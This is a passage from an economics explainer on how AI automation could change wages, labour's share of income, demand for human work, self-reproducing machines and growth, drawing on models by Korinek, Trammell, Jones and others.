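Wages rise at first because the productivity effect of automation outweighs the displacement effect. With ten machines per worker, wages start to fall once AI can do roughly 70 per cent of tasks, because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. By the time AI can do 91 per cent of tasks, workers are no longer scarce, so some do the same tasks as machines and everyone earns what a machine earns.

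Korinek and Suh also consider a case where tasks are even harder to substitute for one another. In that case, with ten machines per worker, wages keep rising until AI can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards they fall by about 85 per cent. Years of rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that wages won't fall later.

### The race between automation and capital

Adding machines delays the fall in wages. When AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, a worker earns 1.2 if there are ten machines for each worker and 10.9 if there are forty. Wages therefore depend on whether investors add machines faster than AI takes over tasks. But once AI can do every task, the wage is 1 no matter how many machines there are.

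Whether AI can ever do every kind of work depends on how complexity is distributed across tasks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), in which Korinek summarises the model, calls this the key difference between the scenarios. If the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity, AI eventually reaches it and can do them all. Without a maximum, some work always remains for people, but wages can still collapse if too few tasks are very complex, because each improvement in AI automates a large share of the remaining work.

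Korinek and Suh calculate how fast automation can proceed before it starts to reduce wage growth. With the numbers they use in their simulations, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run. If the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 per cent a year, wages grow by 2 per cent. Faster automation raises wage growth until the fraction is shrinking by 9 per cent a year, when wages grow by 18 per cent. Beyond that point, capital grows too slowly to keep pace with automation. Wages grow by only 6 per cent if the fraction shrinks by 15 per cent a year, and they collapse if it shrinks by more than 18 per cent.

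They simulate four scenarios, all of which start with machines already doing about 61 per cent of tasks and labour receiving 66 per cent of income:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| The tasks left to people shrink by 1% a year | They grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| AI can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before AI can do everything |
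| AI can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| AI quickly takes over many tasks, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the scenario with a long tail, wages recover because investors eventually build enough machines to make the remaining human tasks scarce again. Someone who lost their income in year three would wait six years for that recovery. Policies that would help them through a temporary slump might be inadequate if AI went on to take over the remaining tasks.

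A shortage of chips could delay the fall in wages. If an advance suddenly made it possible to automate many tasks, firms would at first lack the compute to do so, and people would keep doing the work at the same pay. Korinek and Suh find that wages then fall as the compute arrives, until machines have fully taken over those tasks, and rise again with further investment. Total pay follows a steadier path in Restrepo's model, but that result depends on leaving out capital other than compute. Korinek and Suh include such capital, and the owners of existing buildings and equipment gain while wages are falling.

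### How far wages would fall

Restrepo's optimistic result and Korinek and Suh's collapse can be reconciled because they measure wages against different baselines. In the table above, the wage after full automation is 1, exactly what people would earn without machines, so Restrepo's guarantee holds even though the wage has fallen a long way from its peak. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with an economy already rich in machines, and their equations put the wage after the collapse about 64 per cent below where it began.

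That figure deserves little confidence because it depends on the assumption that one machine is exactly as productive as one worker at every task. If machines were relatively poor at some tasks, people could specialise in those and earn more, as the delivery workers do in the meal economy. Trammell calls the calculation of a low final wage misguided, because other equally reasonable paths from today's economy to full automation give completely different answers. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the path used in the model. The model is more useful for showing that wages can fall suddenly after a long rise than for predicting their final level.

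Scarce resources make the outlook worse in this model too. Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10 per cent of income. Even in the scenario with slow automation, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour loses its scarcity value after 25. The shortage makes further investment less profitable, so capital stops growing while automation continues. This result assumes that technology does not otherwise improve. AI that sped up research could raise wages again.

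Workers also differ more in reality than in the basic model. If people differ in the most complex task they can do, AI overtakes them one after another. Korinek and Suh find that the shrinking group who can still do tasks AI can't could then earn ever more, while everyone else would earn only what it costs to use a machine for the same work. People who had spent years learning a skill would lose the most when AI mastered it.

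A more recent model shows how unequal the effects could be well before AGI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme case, with no probability attached, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 but does not directly affect physical jobs. GDP is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 60 per cent, total pay (GDP times labour's share) is almost the same as without AI. But wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, wages in other occupations are 34 per cent higher, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

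## Would demand for human-made goods and services keep labour valuable?

Demand for human-made goods and services could keep labour valuable even if machines could do every kind of work, because customers sometimes prefer a person. This demand will probably slow the fall in labour's share of income, but is unlikely to hold the share near today's level. Models in which the share falls to zero usually assume that enough compute can make up for the absence of a person, as Restrepo does for supplementary work. That assumption is doubtful for a football match or a priest hearing confession.

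Philip Trammell uses the term "human-intrinsic goods" for goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. In an essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he shows how they could push labour's share of income towards 100 per cent, then explains why he doubts that they will.

### How labour's share could approach 100 per cent

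Suppose people consume only machine-made goods, K, and human work, L. Their satisfaction, or utility, is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human work only 1, so these people have a mild taste for human service. Each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, with machine goods adding 10e^−K and human work adding e^−L. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to this added utility, so spending on each good is proportional to its quantity times the utility of an extra unit. In the table, L stays at 1 because the number of people is limited, while K grows as machines multiply.

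| Machine goods (K) | Spending on machine goods | Spending on human work | Labour's share | Machine goods that one unit of human work buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% | 810 |

Between the first and last rows, machine goods increase fivefold, but the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of nearly 3,000. Spending therefore shifts almost entirely to human work, although that work still provides only about 6 per cent of utility. In general, labour's share rises if doubling the quantity of machine goods more than halves the value of an extra unit.

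Similarly, AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that farm machinery and computers transformed the economy but receive only a small fraction of total spending.

### Why most growth models leave this out

Most growth models have a single good, called output, which people can either consume or turn into machines at a fixed rate. In these models, labour can keep a high share of income only if producing everything, including machines, still requires people. Trammell finds it more plausible that robots will build robots while audiences still want human musicians. A model can allow for this by separating the production of machines from the production of consumer goods. Labour's share may then recover sooner if robots need no human builders, because machine-made goods become plentiful faster.

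Such models also tend to assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same way. This rules out luxuries, which economists define as things that take up a larger share of people's budgets as they get richer. Human work is a luxury in Trammell's example. At the prices in the middle row of the table, somebody with less than 38 per cent of the average budget buys no human work. The average person spends 52 per cent of their budget on it, a person with twice the average budget spends 68 per cent, and an extremely rich person spends almost 85 per cent. Starting from the middle row, doubling the supply of both machine goods and human work would raise labour's share, even though human work would be no scarcer relative to machine goods.

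### Beaches, lawsuits and philanthropy

Other things besides human time would stay scarce. Trammell's examples include natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. If people in the example valued a fixed supply of beaches exactly as much as human work, labour's share would approach 50 per cent instead of 100. With nine such goods, it would approach 10 per cent. Other scarce goods therefore limit labour's share, but they would drive it to zero only if they kept growing in number or value. Neither kind of good is close to dominating the economy now. Trammell reports that mining makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP and arts, entertainment and recreation 1.1 per cent. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation amount to less than 0.6 per cent of GDP.

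Contests could also absorb a lot of machine output. Each side in a lawsuit wants better lawyers than the other, so both may keep buying more legal work even if neither gains. In what Trammell considers a natural central case, doubling the supply of machine lawyers halves their price, and their share of spending stays constant. That would again limit labour's share without eliminating it. For labour's share to fall towards zero, each doubling of supply would have to lower the price by less than half, as it might for weapons in a war that the larger force is almost certain to win. In litigation, the price would probably fall by more than half, because once both sides have excellent lawyers, the evidence decides the case. The argument that contests could push labour's share towards zero is therefore strongest for military competition, though rivals could agree to limit their arsenals.

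Some wants may be very slow to satiate. Trammell imagines a philanthropist who uses machines to create happy artificial minds and values each new mind as much as the last. Suppose everyone in the example valued a unit of machine goods used this way at 0.01, a thousandth of the value of the first unit they consume themselves. Labour's share would then fall from 79 per cent with 10 units of machine goods to 27 per cent with 100 and less than 4 per cent with 1,000.

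Few people have such preferences today. But those who always want more capital save more, so over time they could own most of it. Trammell adds that two people competing to be the richest could have the same effect. The logic is sound, but it assumes their fortunes survive taxes, heirs and bad investments for a very long time.

### The cost of time

Enjoying a human performance takes time that the audience could spend on something else. In Trammell's model, if an hour of machine entertainment is worth more to people than an hour at a concert, they spend no time at concerts, even if the tickets are free. Similarly, most people would not go back to travelling by horse even if they were given one. This objection is more worrying for workers than the others because it implies that performers' pay, and not only their share of income, could fall to zero.

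Trammell expects passengers to prefer driverless taxis for similar reasons, and early evidence supports this. Obi, a ride-price comparison company, found that in December 2025 the median fare was $17.25 with the driverless service Waymo, $14.94 with Uber and $12.99 with Lyft. Heise's *Waymo robotaxis are more expensive and arrive later than the competition* reports that more than 70 per cent of the Waymo customers Obi surveyed said they preferred it to its competitors. However, these customers had already chosen Waymo, and few passengers ever hired a taxi for the driver's company.

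The all-or-nothing result holds only if every hour of an activity is as enjoyable as the last. If people get bored, they will sometimes choose the concert even when N is above 1. Trammell also notes that a short performance can contain a lot of labour, as when a song took years to write. Some human services take up none of the buyer's time. Parents who hire a nanny gain time, and may still care a great deal whether the nanny is human.

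### New things to buy

New inventions are a better reason to doubt that labour's share will stay high. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that songs would eventually take up nearly all spending, because people can use only so many horses, cheeses and yurts. A thousand years later, songs still take up almost no spending, because people invented goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

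The same thing can happen in the two-good example. With 5 units of machine goods, labour's share is 52 per cent. If machine output grows tenfold and the machines produce more of the same goods, labour's share rises to almost 100 per cent. If they instead produce 5 units each of ten different goods, all as useful as the first, labour's share falls to 10 per cent. In that second case, one unit of human work still buys 5.5 units of machine goods, and workers have more kinds to choose from. Labour's share has fallen without any fall in pay, so this is relative decoupling.

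Trammell compares human identity to a brand. Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth, although many customers are fond of it and the company controls its supply. Competitors took most of the growth in the market by inventing alternatives, without copying the drink perfectly. AI that could do research would presumably invent alternatives to human services much faster.

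The comparison is weaker where the appeal lies in people competing with each other. Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, observes that chess became more popular after computers surpassed the best players, because audiences enjoy watching people test their limits. Trammell accepts that no machine may ever replace Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen. But even if they are never replaced, their share of spending could fall if people spend most of their growing incomes on other things.

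### What people buy as they get richer

*What will be scarce?*, by the economist Imas, makes the best case against Trammell's pessimism. Imas thinks performers are too narrow an example and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality in a "relational sector". These fields employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall, but expects it to remain substantial because as people get richer, they want more human attention and more things that others can't have.

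Spending patterns give some support to the idea that demand for human-made goods and services would keep labour valuable. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2018) traced the labour used throughout the supply chains of what households buy, and found that richer households spent a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services throughout 1980 to 2015.

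This demand has not been strong enough to protect labour's share. In Hubmer's model, rising incomes offset the replacement of workers by machines until the early 1980s. Equipment prices then fell faster, and labour's share declined. Rising incomes may still have raised some people's pay. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* estimates that higher and more unequal household incomes explain 42 per cent of the rise in high-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016, and also raised low-skilled workers' relative wages.

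In a reply posted under Imas's essay, Trammell objects that comparing rich and poor people today shows only how people spend extra money when the same goods are on sale. The rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human-made things since the Dark Ages. Average incomes have since grown enormously, yet spending on performers is still close to zero as a share of total spending. Imas argues that cheap factory goods displaced artisans while most households were too poor to care who made what they bought, and that this displacement could reverse once factory goods cost almost nothing.

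Neither argument shows how large the relational sector would be once machines could do its work. Hospitals employ nurses to insert drips and turn patients as well as to comfort them, and for now no machine can do all of that. We therefore can't infer much from the 50 million jobs about how many patients would pay for a human nurse if a robot were equally good. Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated its cafés, then decided it had gone too far and hired more baristas. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and better seats, so it is hard to tell how much customers valued the baristas themselves.

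### Will customers pay extra for a person?

People say they value human work more. In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written or helped write it.

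Experiments with real money have found a much weaker preference for human-made work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a story by the AI model GPT-4. They told half that an AI had written it and let the rest believe that an acclaimed novelist had. Participants then chose how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, or how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. Those who knew about the AI rated the story clearly lower, but the two groups' average offers differed by only about 1 per cent in money and 2 per cent in time. About a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even they did not do so. However, all participants had already read half the story when they made their offers, and some might never have started one labelled as AI-written.

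Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, created a small market for computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals designed games with an AI coding agent, while an AI designed others by itself from a single prompt. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play an AI's game for about a minute and 37 cents to play an amateur's. The professionals' games did better than the amateurs' but worse than the AI's. Buyers who did not know who had designed the games paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's, and those who did know paid 6.0 cents more. The gap between the two premiums was well within the margin of error. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

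This is good evidence against relying on "human-made" labels to protect ordinary creative jobs, but it is a weak test of demand for purely human work. An AI wrote the code for every game, so buyers compared a person who used AI with an AI working alone. The buyers also never met the designers, and a computer game is easy to copy. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure whether the results apply to markets dominated by stars, such as music.

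Demand for human work may be stronger when the product is unique. Imas describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints. Human-made prints gained 44 per cent in value when only one copy existed, but AI-generated prints gained only 21 per cent, apparently because buyers felt that an AI could always make another. This premium depends on few people having the product, so it may enrich some artists without creating many jobs.

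Personal care is a more promising source of employment. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley, who asked 2,357 American adults which of 940 occupations AI should be allowed to take over. Support for automation rose from 30 to 58 per cent of occupations when Friis and Riley described an AI that was better and cheaper than people. Respondents still rejected automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people can prefer a human listener even when they think an AI's replies are better.

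None of this shows what people would pay for human care if a good machine cost a hundredth as much. Susskind doubts that customers would still prefer people however much machines improved, and suggests that some may come to prefer automated services. He thinks human listeners have one advantage, at least until AI can feel emotions, because some people want somebody to share their suffering as well as understand it.

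### A high share for whom?

Even if labour's share stayed high, most workers might receive little of it. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and an output of 100, of which they receive 55, or 0.55 each. Output then grows to 1,000 while labour's share falls to 40 per cent, so workers receive 400. If they divide it equally, each gets 4, more than seven times as much as before. If one star worker earns 390 of the 400, the other 99 get about 0.1 each, over 80 per cent less than before.

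Which outcome is more likely depends on the kind of human work people want. One singer can entertain millions through recordings and broadcasts, whereas a childminder can look after only a few children. Trammell suggests that wages could fall for everyone except a few exceptional musicians. Strong demand for human care would spread income more widely than strong demand for human entertainment.

Carers' pay would also depend on how many displaced workers went into care. In Trammell's example the supply of human work is fixed, but in practice accountants and programmers who lost their jobs could retrain as carers or teaching assistants. Suppose the supply of human services doubled from 1 unit to 2, while the quantity of machine goods and customers' preference for human company stayed the same. Measured in machine goods, pay per unit would fall by 63 per cent and total pay by 26 per cent.

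## Can AI-driven growth continue without human workers, savers and customers?

AI-driven growth could in principle continue without human workers, savings from wages or customers who live on wages. It cannot yet, because people still do essential work throughout the making and use of AI. This need for human labour is the firmest limit on growth today, and it could last well after growth stops depending on workers' savings. Losing workers' spending would not end growth permanently, but it could cause a deep slump during the transition.

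The AI innovation loop turns output into compute and compute back into output, partly through research. For example, if a company plans to rent out AI engineers, the loop stalls unless people build and wire its data centre, investors pay for the building before it earns anything, and clients can afford the engineers.

### Machines that make machines

Growth would no longer need more workers if machines could reproduce themselves, so that an economy could turn machines into more machines without adding people. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, machines can do everything workers do:

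output = A × K + B × L

K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Each machine produces A, and each worker produces B. If output is measured in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Suppose 100 machines produce the equivalent of 30 new ones a year. Their owners consume half of that and keep the rest as 15 new machines, while 5 old ones wear out. The stock grows by 10 per cent a year, to 110 machines and then 121, without new workers or new ideas. If better designs doubled what each machine produces, growth would rise to 25 per cent, and continual improvement would keep raising it.

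Ordinary equipment alone cannot sustain growth. A bakery that keeps buying ovens without hiring bakers gets less from each new oven, until replacing worn-out ovens uses up everything it saves. Growth can continue past this limit even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people, provided the elasticity of substitution between them is above one. The machines must also produce enough, and their owners must save enough, to add new machines after replacing those that wear out.

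Trammell and Korinek point out that even expensive self-reproducing machines will eventually be worth building if they can do all work at a fixed cost and wages keep rising. For example, if a machine worker costs $60,000 a year, a human worker costs $50,000 and wages grow by 2 per cent a year, the machine becomes cheaper after about nine years.

Machines might also become able to build more machines before they can make everything consumers want. Suppose the stock of machines grows by 10 per cent a year, but consumer goods still need people, who receive 60 per cent of the income from making them. In a version of the model where that share stays fixed, consumption grows by about 4 per cent a year, and workers' total income grows at the same rate. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case because it requires the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in making consumer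 goods to be exactly one. If the elasticity were lower, the number of people and their productivity would limit consumption, however many machines there were.

Natural resources could slow self-reproducing machines too, but Trammell and Korinek estimate that resources receive less than 5 per cent of income. If their share stayed at 5 per cent and machines could do all the work, technology that improved by 1 per cent a year would support output growth of 20 per cent a year, compared with about 1.5 per cent under today's division of income. Humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight.

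That is a lot of room, but fast growth would use it up quickly. If energy use grew by 20 per cent a year, it would increase 5,000-fold in about 47 years. After that, growth could continue only if machines produced more from the same energy. Resource limits are therefore more likely to slow AI-driven growth eventually than to prevent it from starting.

Data up to 2025 showed little sign of self-reproducing machines. Trammell and Korinek report that growth was not accelerating and that information technology's share of the capital stock was not rising rapidly. The supply chains for robots and computers also gave little evidence that explosive growth was approaching. In slides from 2026, Korinek lists a large flow of money, chips, talent and energy into AI as an early symptom of take-off. Spending on data centres fits that description, but it would also fit an investment boom that later disappointed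 investors.

### The slowest essential task

Many economists doubt that AI will soon speed up growth much, because production depends on tasks that cannot easily replace one another. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls these tasks "weak links". For example, unlimited software does not help a builder who is waiting for an electrician.

Computers are the standard example of rapid technical progress that did not speed up economic growth. Jones estimates that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s (cited in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). American income per person still grew at about 2 per cent a year, as it had since 1870. Computers became so cheap that their share of income stayed small, while the work they could not do stayed expensive.

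Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines could do part of the economy's work in unlimited quantities while everything else stayed the same. If that work now accounts for a fraction s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to three cases. In the middle row, machines replace half of all labour, which is roughly the share Jones and Tonetti use to represent cognitive work.

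| Work machines can do without limit | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, 33% of GDP | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything, 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. At that level, free and unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, though, which economists have estimated from technologies that could do much less than AI.

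The calculation also assumes the replaced workers stay idle. If they all retrained and became as productive as the people already doing the remaining jobs, the labour available for those jobs would double. By the same equations, with other capital fixed, output would then rise by almost half. Few accountants could quickly become electricians, so the smaller figure is more relevant to the first few years and the larger one to later decades.

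Weak links can also explain why past automation did not accelerate growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in 2019 that the growth rate can stay constant while machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Whenever the number of human tasks halves, each remaining task can have twice as many workers. People therefore remain the scarce input until machines can do practically everything. The same model allows explosive growth if machines fully automate both production and research.

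Jones and Tonetti simulate how quickly growth could accelerate if automation produces new ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines continue to improve as they have across American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model's assumptions must fail before then.

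These dates are very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and they estimated which tasks firms had automated in the past by asking ChatGPT. The fast simulation also starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the historical rate. A more robust finding is that growth in the slow simulation is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do all tasks or never do the last 3 per cent. Steady growth today is therefore weak evidence that people will always be necessary.

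The outcome for workers depends entirely on those last tasks. If people must always do some essential work, machines eventually become so plentiful that their share of income falls to zero and labour receives all income. Growth then slows to the rate at which people become more productive, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. If machines can do the last tasks too, growth explodes and labour's share falls to zero. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement over AI's effect on growth to how seriously people take weak links. Weak links are a strong reason to expect delay, but not proof that AI will never do the remaining work.

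### When AI does the research

AI might remove the weak links sooner if it could do the research needed to automate them. How much this would speed up growth depends on how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology advances.

Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that, across the whole economy, 10 per cent more research effort eventually improves technology by only about 3.3 per cent. Suppose AI researchers make technology 10 per cent more productive, and the economy uses the proceeds to run 10 per cent more of them. The extra researchers eventually add another 3.3 per cent, which funds enough research to add 1.1 per cent, and so on. The gains shrink each round and total about 15 per cent. Automating research alone would therefore not make growth explode, although a sudden increase in the number of AI researchers could speed it up for years.

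The feedback looks much stronger in computing. By the same measure, 10 per cent more research effort may eventually improve software by more than 10 per cent, and computer chips by about 50 per cent. Each round of improvement would then be larger than the last. These estimates may be too high, because software and chip research also benefited from discoveries in other fields, and software research benefited from growing computing power.

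Other obstacles could slow automated research. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a million researchers may not finish much sooner than a thousand. AI may also need information that only real production generates, such as how a new alloy behaves after five years in a bridge. And if inventions arrived very quickly, each would lose its value so soon that firms might stop paying to develop them.

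Restrepo considers what happens once AI can do all research as well as all production. The growth rates are then related by a simple formula:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/b)

The number b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The economy-wide estimate above corresponds to a b of about 3, so each time technology doubles, the same research effort improves it only about an eighth as fast. With b at 3, if compute grows by 30 per cent a year, output grows by 40 per cent, of which 30 points come from more compute and 10 from better technology. If society used all its compute for production, output would grow by only 30 per cent.

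Restrepo's model takes the growth of compute as given, so output growth keeps accelerating only if compute growth does. In the full AI innovation loop, some output is spent on compute. If output grew by 40 per cent a year and a fixed share of it were spent on chips at a constant price, compute could not keep growing by only 30 per cent a year. Its growth would speed up, and so would the growth of output. This is why Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating both production and research makes growth accelerate until resources restrain it. Restrepo's steady growth is more plausible if something else, such as the time it takes to build power plants, limits the supply of compute.

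The research part of the loop may have started. Trammell and Korinek report that AI is beginning to contribute to research, and that capital's share in AI research is growing at an accelerating pace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published an independent assessment of the acceleration of AI research and development at Anthropic in October 2026.

Research has weak links of its own. In Jones's example, a person must decide which calculation is worth doing, even though a computer can do it. Research is also only part of the loop. Even if AI models improve faster, firms still have to build chip factories, and better models raise output only when firms find a use for them.

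### Paying for the next machine

Companies have to pay for automation before it earns them money, and AI sales already cover part of that cost. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual pace in the first part of 2026. Companies can spend part of this revenue on more compute, but they also have to cover salaries, electricity and other running costs, so the rest of the money for investment must come from someone's savings.

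At present some of those savings come out of wages, for instance through pension contributions. This creates a possible trap. If AI reduces wages, it also reduces a source of the money that pays for more AI. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation no longer needs that source. They call this point breakaway, and define it by the condition

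saving from capital income + saving from AI income ≥ investment that automation needs

The investment includes replacing worn-out equipment and computers as well as automating new tasks. Suppose it takes 25 of an economy's output of 100, and the owners of capital and AI save half their income.

| Share of income going to capital and AI | Owners' saving | Investment needed | Surplus or shortfall |
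|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 22.5 | 25 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 55% | 27.5 | 25 | +2.5 |

If owners receive 45 per cent of total income, workers must save 2.5 of every 55 units they earn, or automation slows down. If owners receive 55 per cent, they can pay for the automation themselves. The result depends equally on owners' share of income and the fraction of it they save. If they saved 40 per cent of their income instead of 50 per cent, breakaway would require them to receive 62.5 per cent of total income.

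Breakaway can come long before machines do all the work. Owners' savings could cover all the investment while production still relied on people for half of all tasks and might collapse without them. An economy could also automate nearly everything and still depend on workers' savings, if its machines wore out quickly or its owners spent most of what they earned.

An economy could also reach breakaway and then lose it. In Edhan and Hellman's basic version, the last tasks are the most expensive to automate. Automating another 1 per cent of all tasks costs ten times as much when people still do only 1 per cent of them as when they do 10 per cent. Owners have to increase their saving fast enough to cover that cost, unless automation slows as fewer tasks remain.

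Breakaway can get stronger even while output falls. Suppose further automation raises the share of income going to capital and AI from 45 to 55 per cent but reduces output from 100 to 95. Owners then receive 52.25 and save 26.1, up from 22.5. The fall in output alone would have cut their savings by about 1.1, but the shift of income away from workers adds about 4.7. Owners can now fund the required 25 on their own, while workers' pay has dropped from 55 to 42.75.

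It is less clear why firms would automate in a way that lowers output. In Edhan and Hellman's model, output falls when AI takes over more work than it has the capacity to do. A firm that compared costs would normally keep its workers in that situation, but it might replace them if tax rules favoured machines over employees or if managers overestimated what AI could do. Edhan and Hellman take the required pace of automation as given, so they show that the outcome could sustain itself financially, but not that businesses would choose it.

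Breakaway, in which automation becomes financially independent of workers, could happen while their pay is growing. In this model, adding AI capacity always increases owners' savings, but, as in Yango's model, it also raises workers' total pay if AI is not too close a substitute for people.

If pay does disappear, it may be because the number of jobs falls. Edhan and Hellman treat a job as a bundle of essential tasks and assume that it needs a person until machines can do all of them. Suppose each job has ten such tasks, and the tasks machines can do are spread at random across jobs. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, 65 per cent of jobs still need a person. When machines can do 99 per cent of tasks, fewer than 10 per cent of jobs still need one. The people in those jobs could earn as much as before while total pay, and the savings that come from it, shrank towards zero.

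Investors who expect workers' savings to dry up might start relying on them less while they are still worth having. Edhan and Hellman show that this is investors' best strategy if using those savings has a cost, such as fees to banks and funds, and switching away from them quickly is expensive.

The model separates owners from workers more cleanly than real life does. Edhan and Hellman classify savings by the source of the income, not by the person who receives it. When a teacher's pension fund reinvests its dividends, the money counts as saving from capital, although the teacher earned the original contributions by working. Breakaway therefore means independence from current wages but not from people, since many people own some capital.

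### Who would buy the output?

Contrary to a common objection, growth does not have to stop when workers can no longer afford to buy what machines produce, because owners also buy consumer goods and firms buy equipment. Jones and Tonetti's model divides output into consumption, investment and research, and does not require the consumers to be workers.

The table shows what could happen if workers' share of income fell from 55 to 10 per cent, assuming that workers spend everything they earn and owners spend half their income and save the other half.

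| | Before | Firms invest all of owners' savings | Firms find only 30 worth investing in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' spending | 55 | 10 | 7 |
| Owners' spending | 22.5 | 45 | 30 |
| Investment | 22.5 | 45 | 30 |
| Output | 100 | 100 | 67 |

In the middle column, total spending is the same as before. Supermarkets and makers of cheap cars lose most of their customers, while yacht builders and chip factories gain business. The change would be painful for many firms and terrible for workers, but output would not fall once the economy had adjusted.

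The last column shows where the objection is right. Owners want to save 45, but firms see only 30 worth of profitable projects. The other 15 goes unspent, so some goods go unsold and firms cut production. That reduces everyone's income, which reduces spending again. The decline stops when output has fallen by a third, because owners then save only 30. There are as many machines as before, but some of them sit idle.

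Lower interest rates normally prevent a demand shortfall, because they make more projects profitable and saving less attractive. But central banks cannot cut rates far below zero, and even very cheap credit may not persuade a firm to expand when its customers are disappearing. The government could also help prevent a shortfall by spending the money that owners do not.

The danger of a slump should be smallest once machines can reproduce themselves. If 100 machines can produce 30 more in a year, investors have a very profitable use for their savings, and Trammell and Korinek's model implies high interest rates. A slump is more likely earlier, when AI has already reduced many people's pay but a shortage of electricians, building sites or power still limits how much firms can invest. Growth could falter in that period for lack of customers, even if it would not depend on wage earners' spending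 later.

AI-run firms cannot keep growth going just by trading with one another. Growth requires somebody to consume more or to keep adding to the stock of capital. Suppose an automated mine sells $10 million of ore to a chip factory, the factory sells $30 million of chips to a data centre, and the data centre sells $5 million of computing to the mine. Sales total $45 million, but they add only $30 million to GDP, the value of the chips, because the ore and the computing are used up in making other things. If the chips only replace worn-out ones, the economy's capacity does not expand.

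The investors could be a small group of owners. They might invest now to consume more later, or because they want wealth and influence for their own sake. In the second case, machines could go on making machines even if few people consumed what the economy ultimately produced. GDP would grow, but most people would get nothing from it. These models leave out the political question of whether governments would allow such an economy to continue.

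Lost wages could also do damage more slowly, by reducing investment. According to Edhan and Hellman, the economists Sachs and Kotlikoff showed in 2012 how machines that displace workers can reduce the savings that pay for later capital. Suppose retired people own all the machines and spend everything they receive, while workers save a fifth of their pay. If pay totals 55, workers save 11, enough to replace 10 worth of worn-out machines and add 1. If AI cuts pay to 40, they save 8 and the stock of machines shrinks by 2. The current owners enjoy higher returns, but the next generation inherits less capital, which can lower output and reduce wages further.

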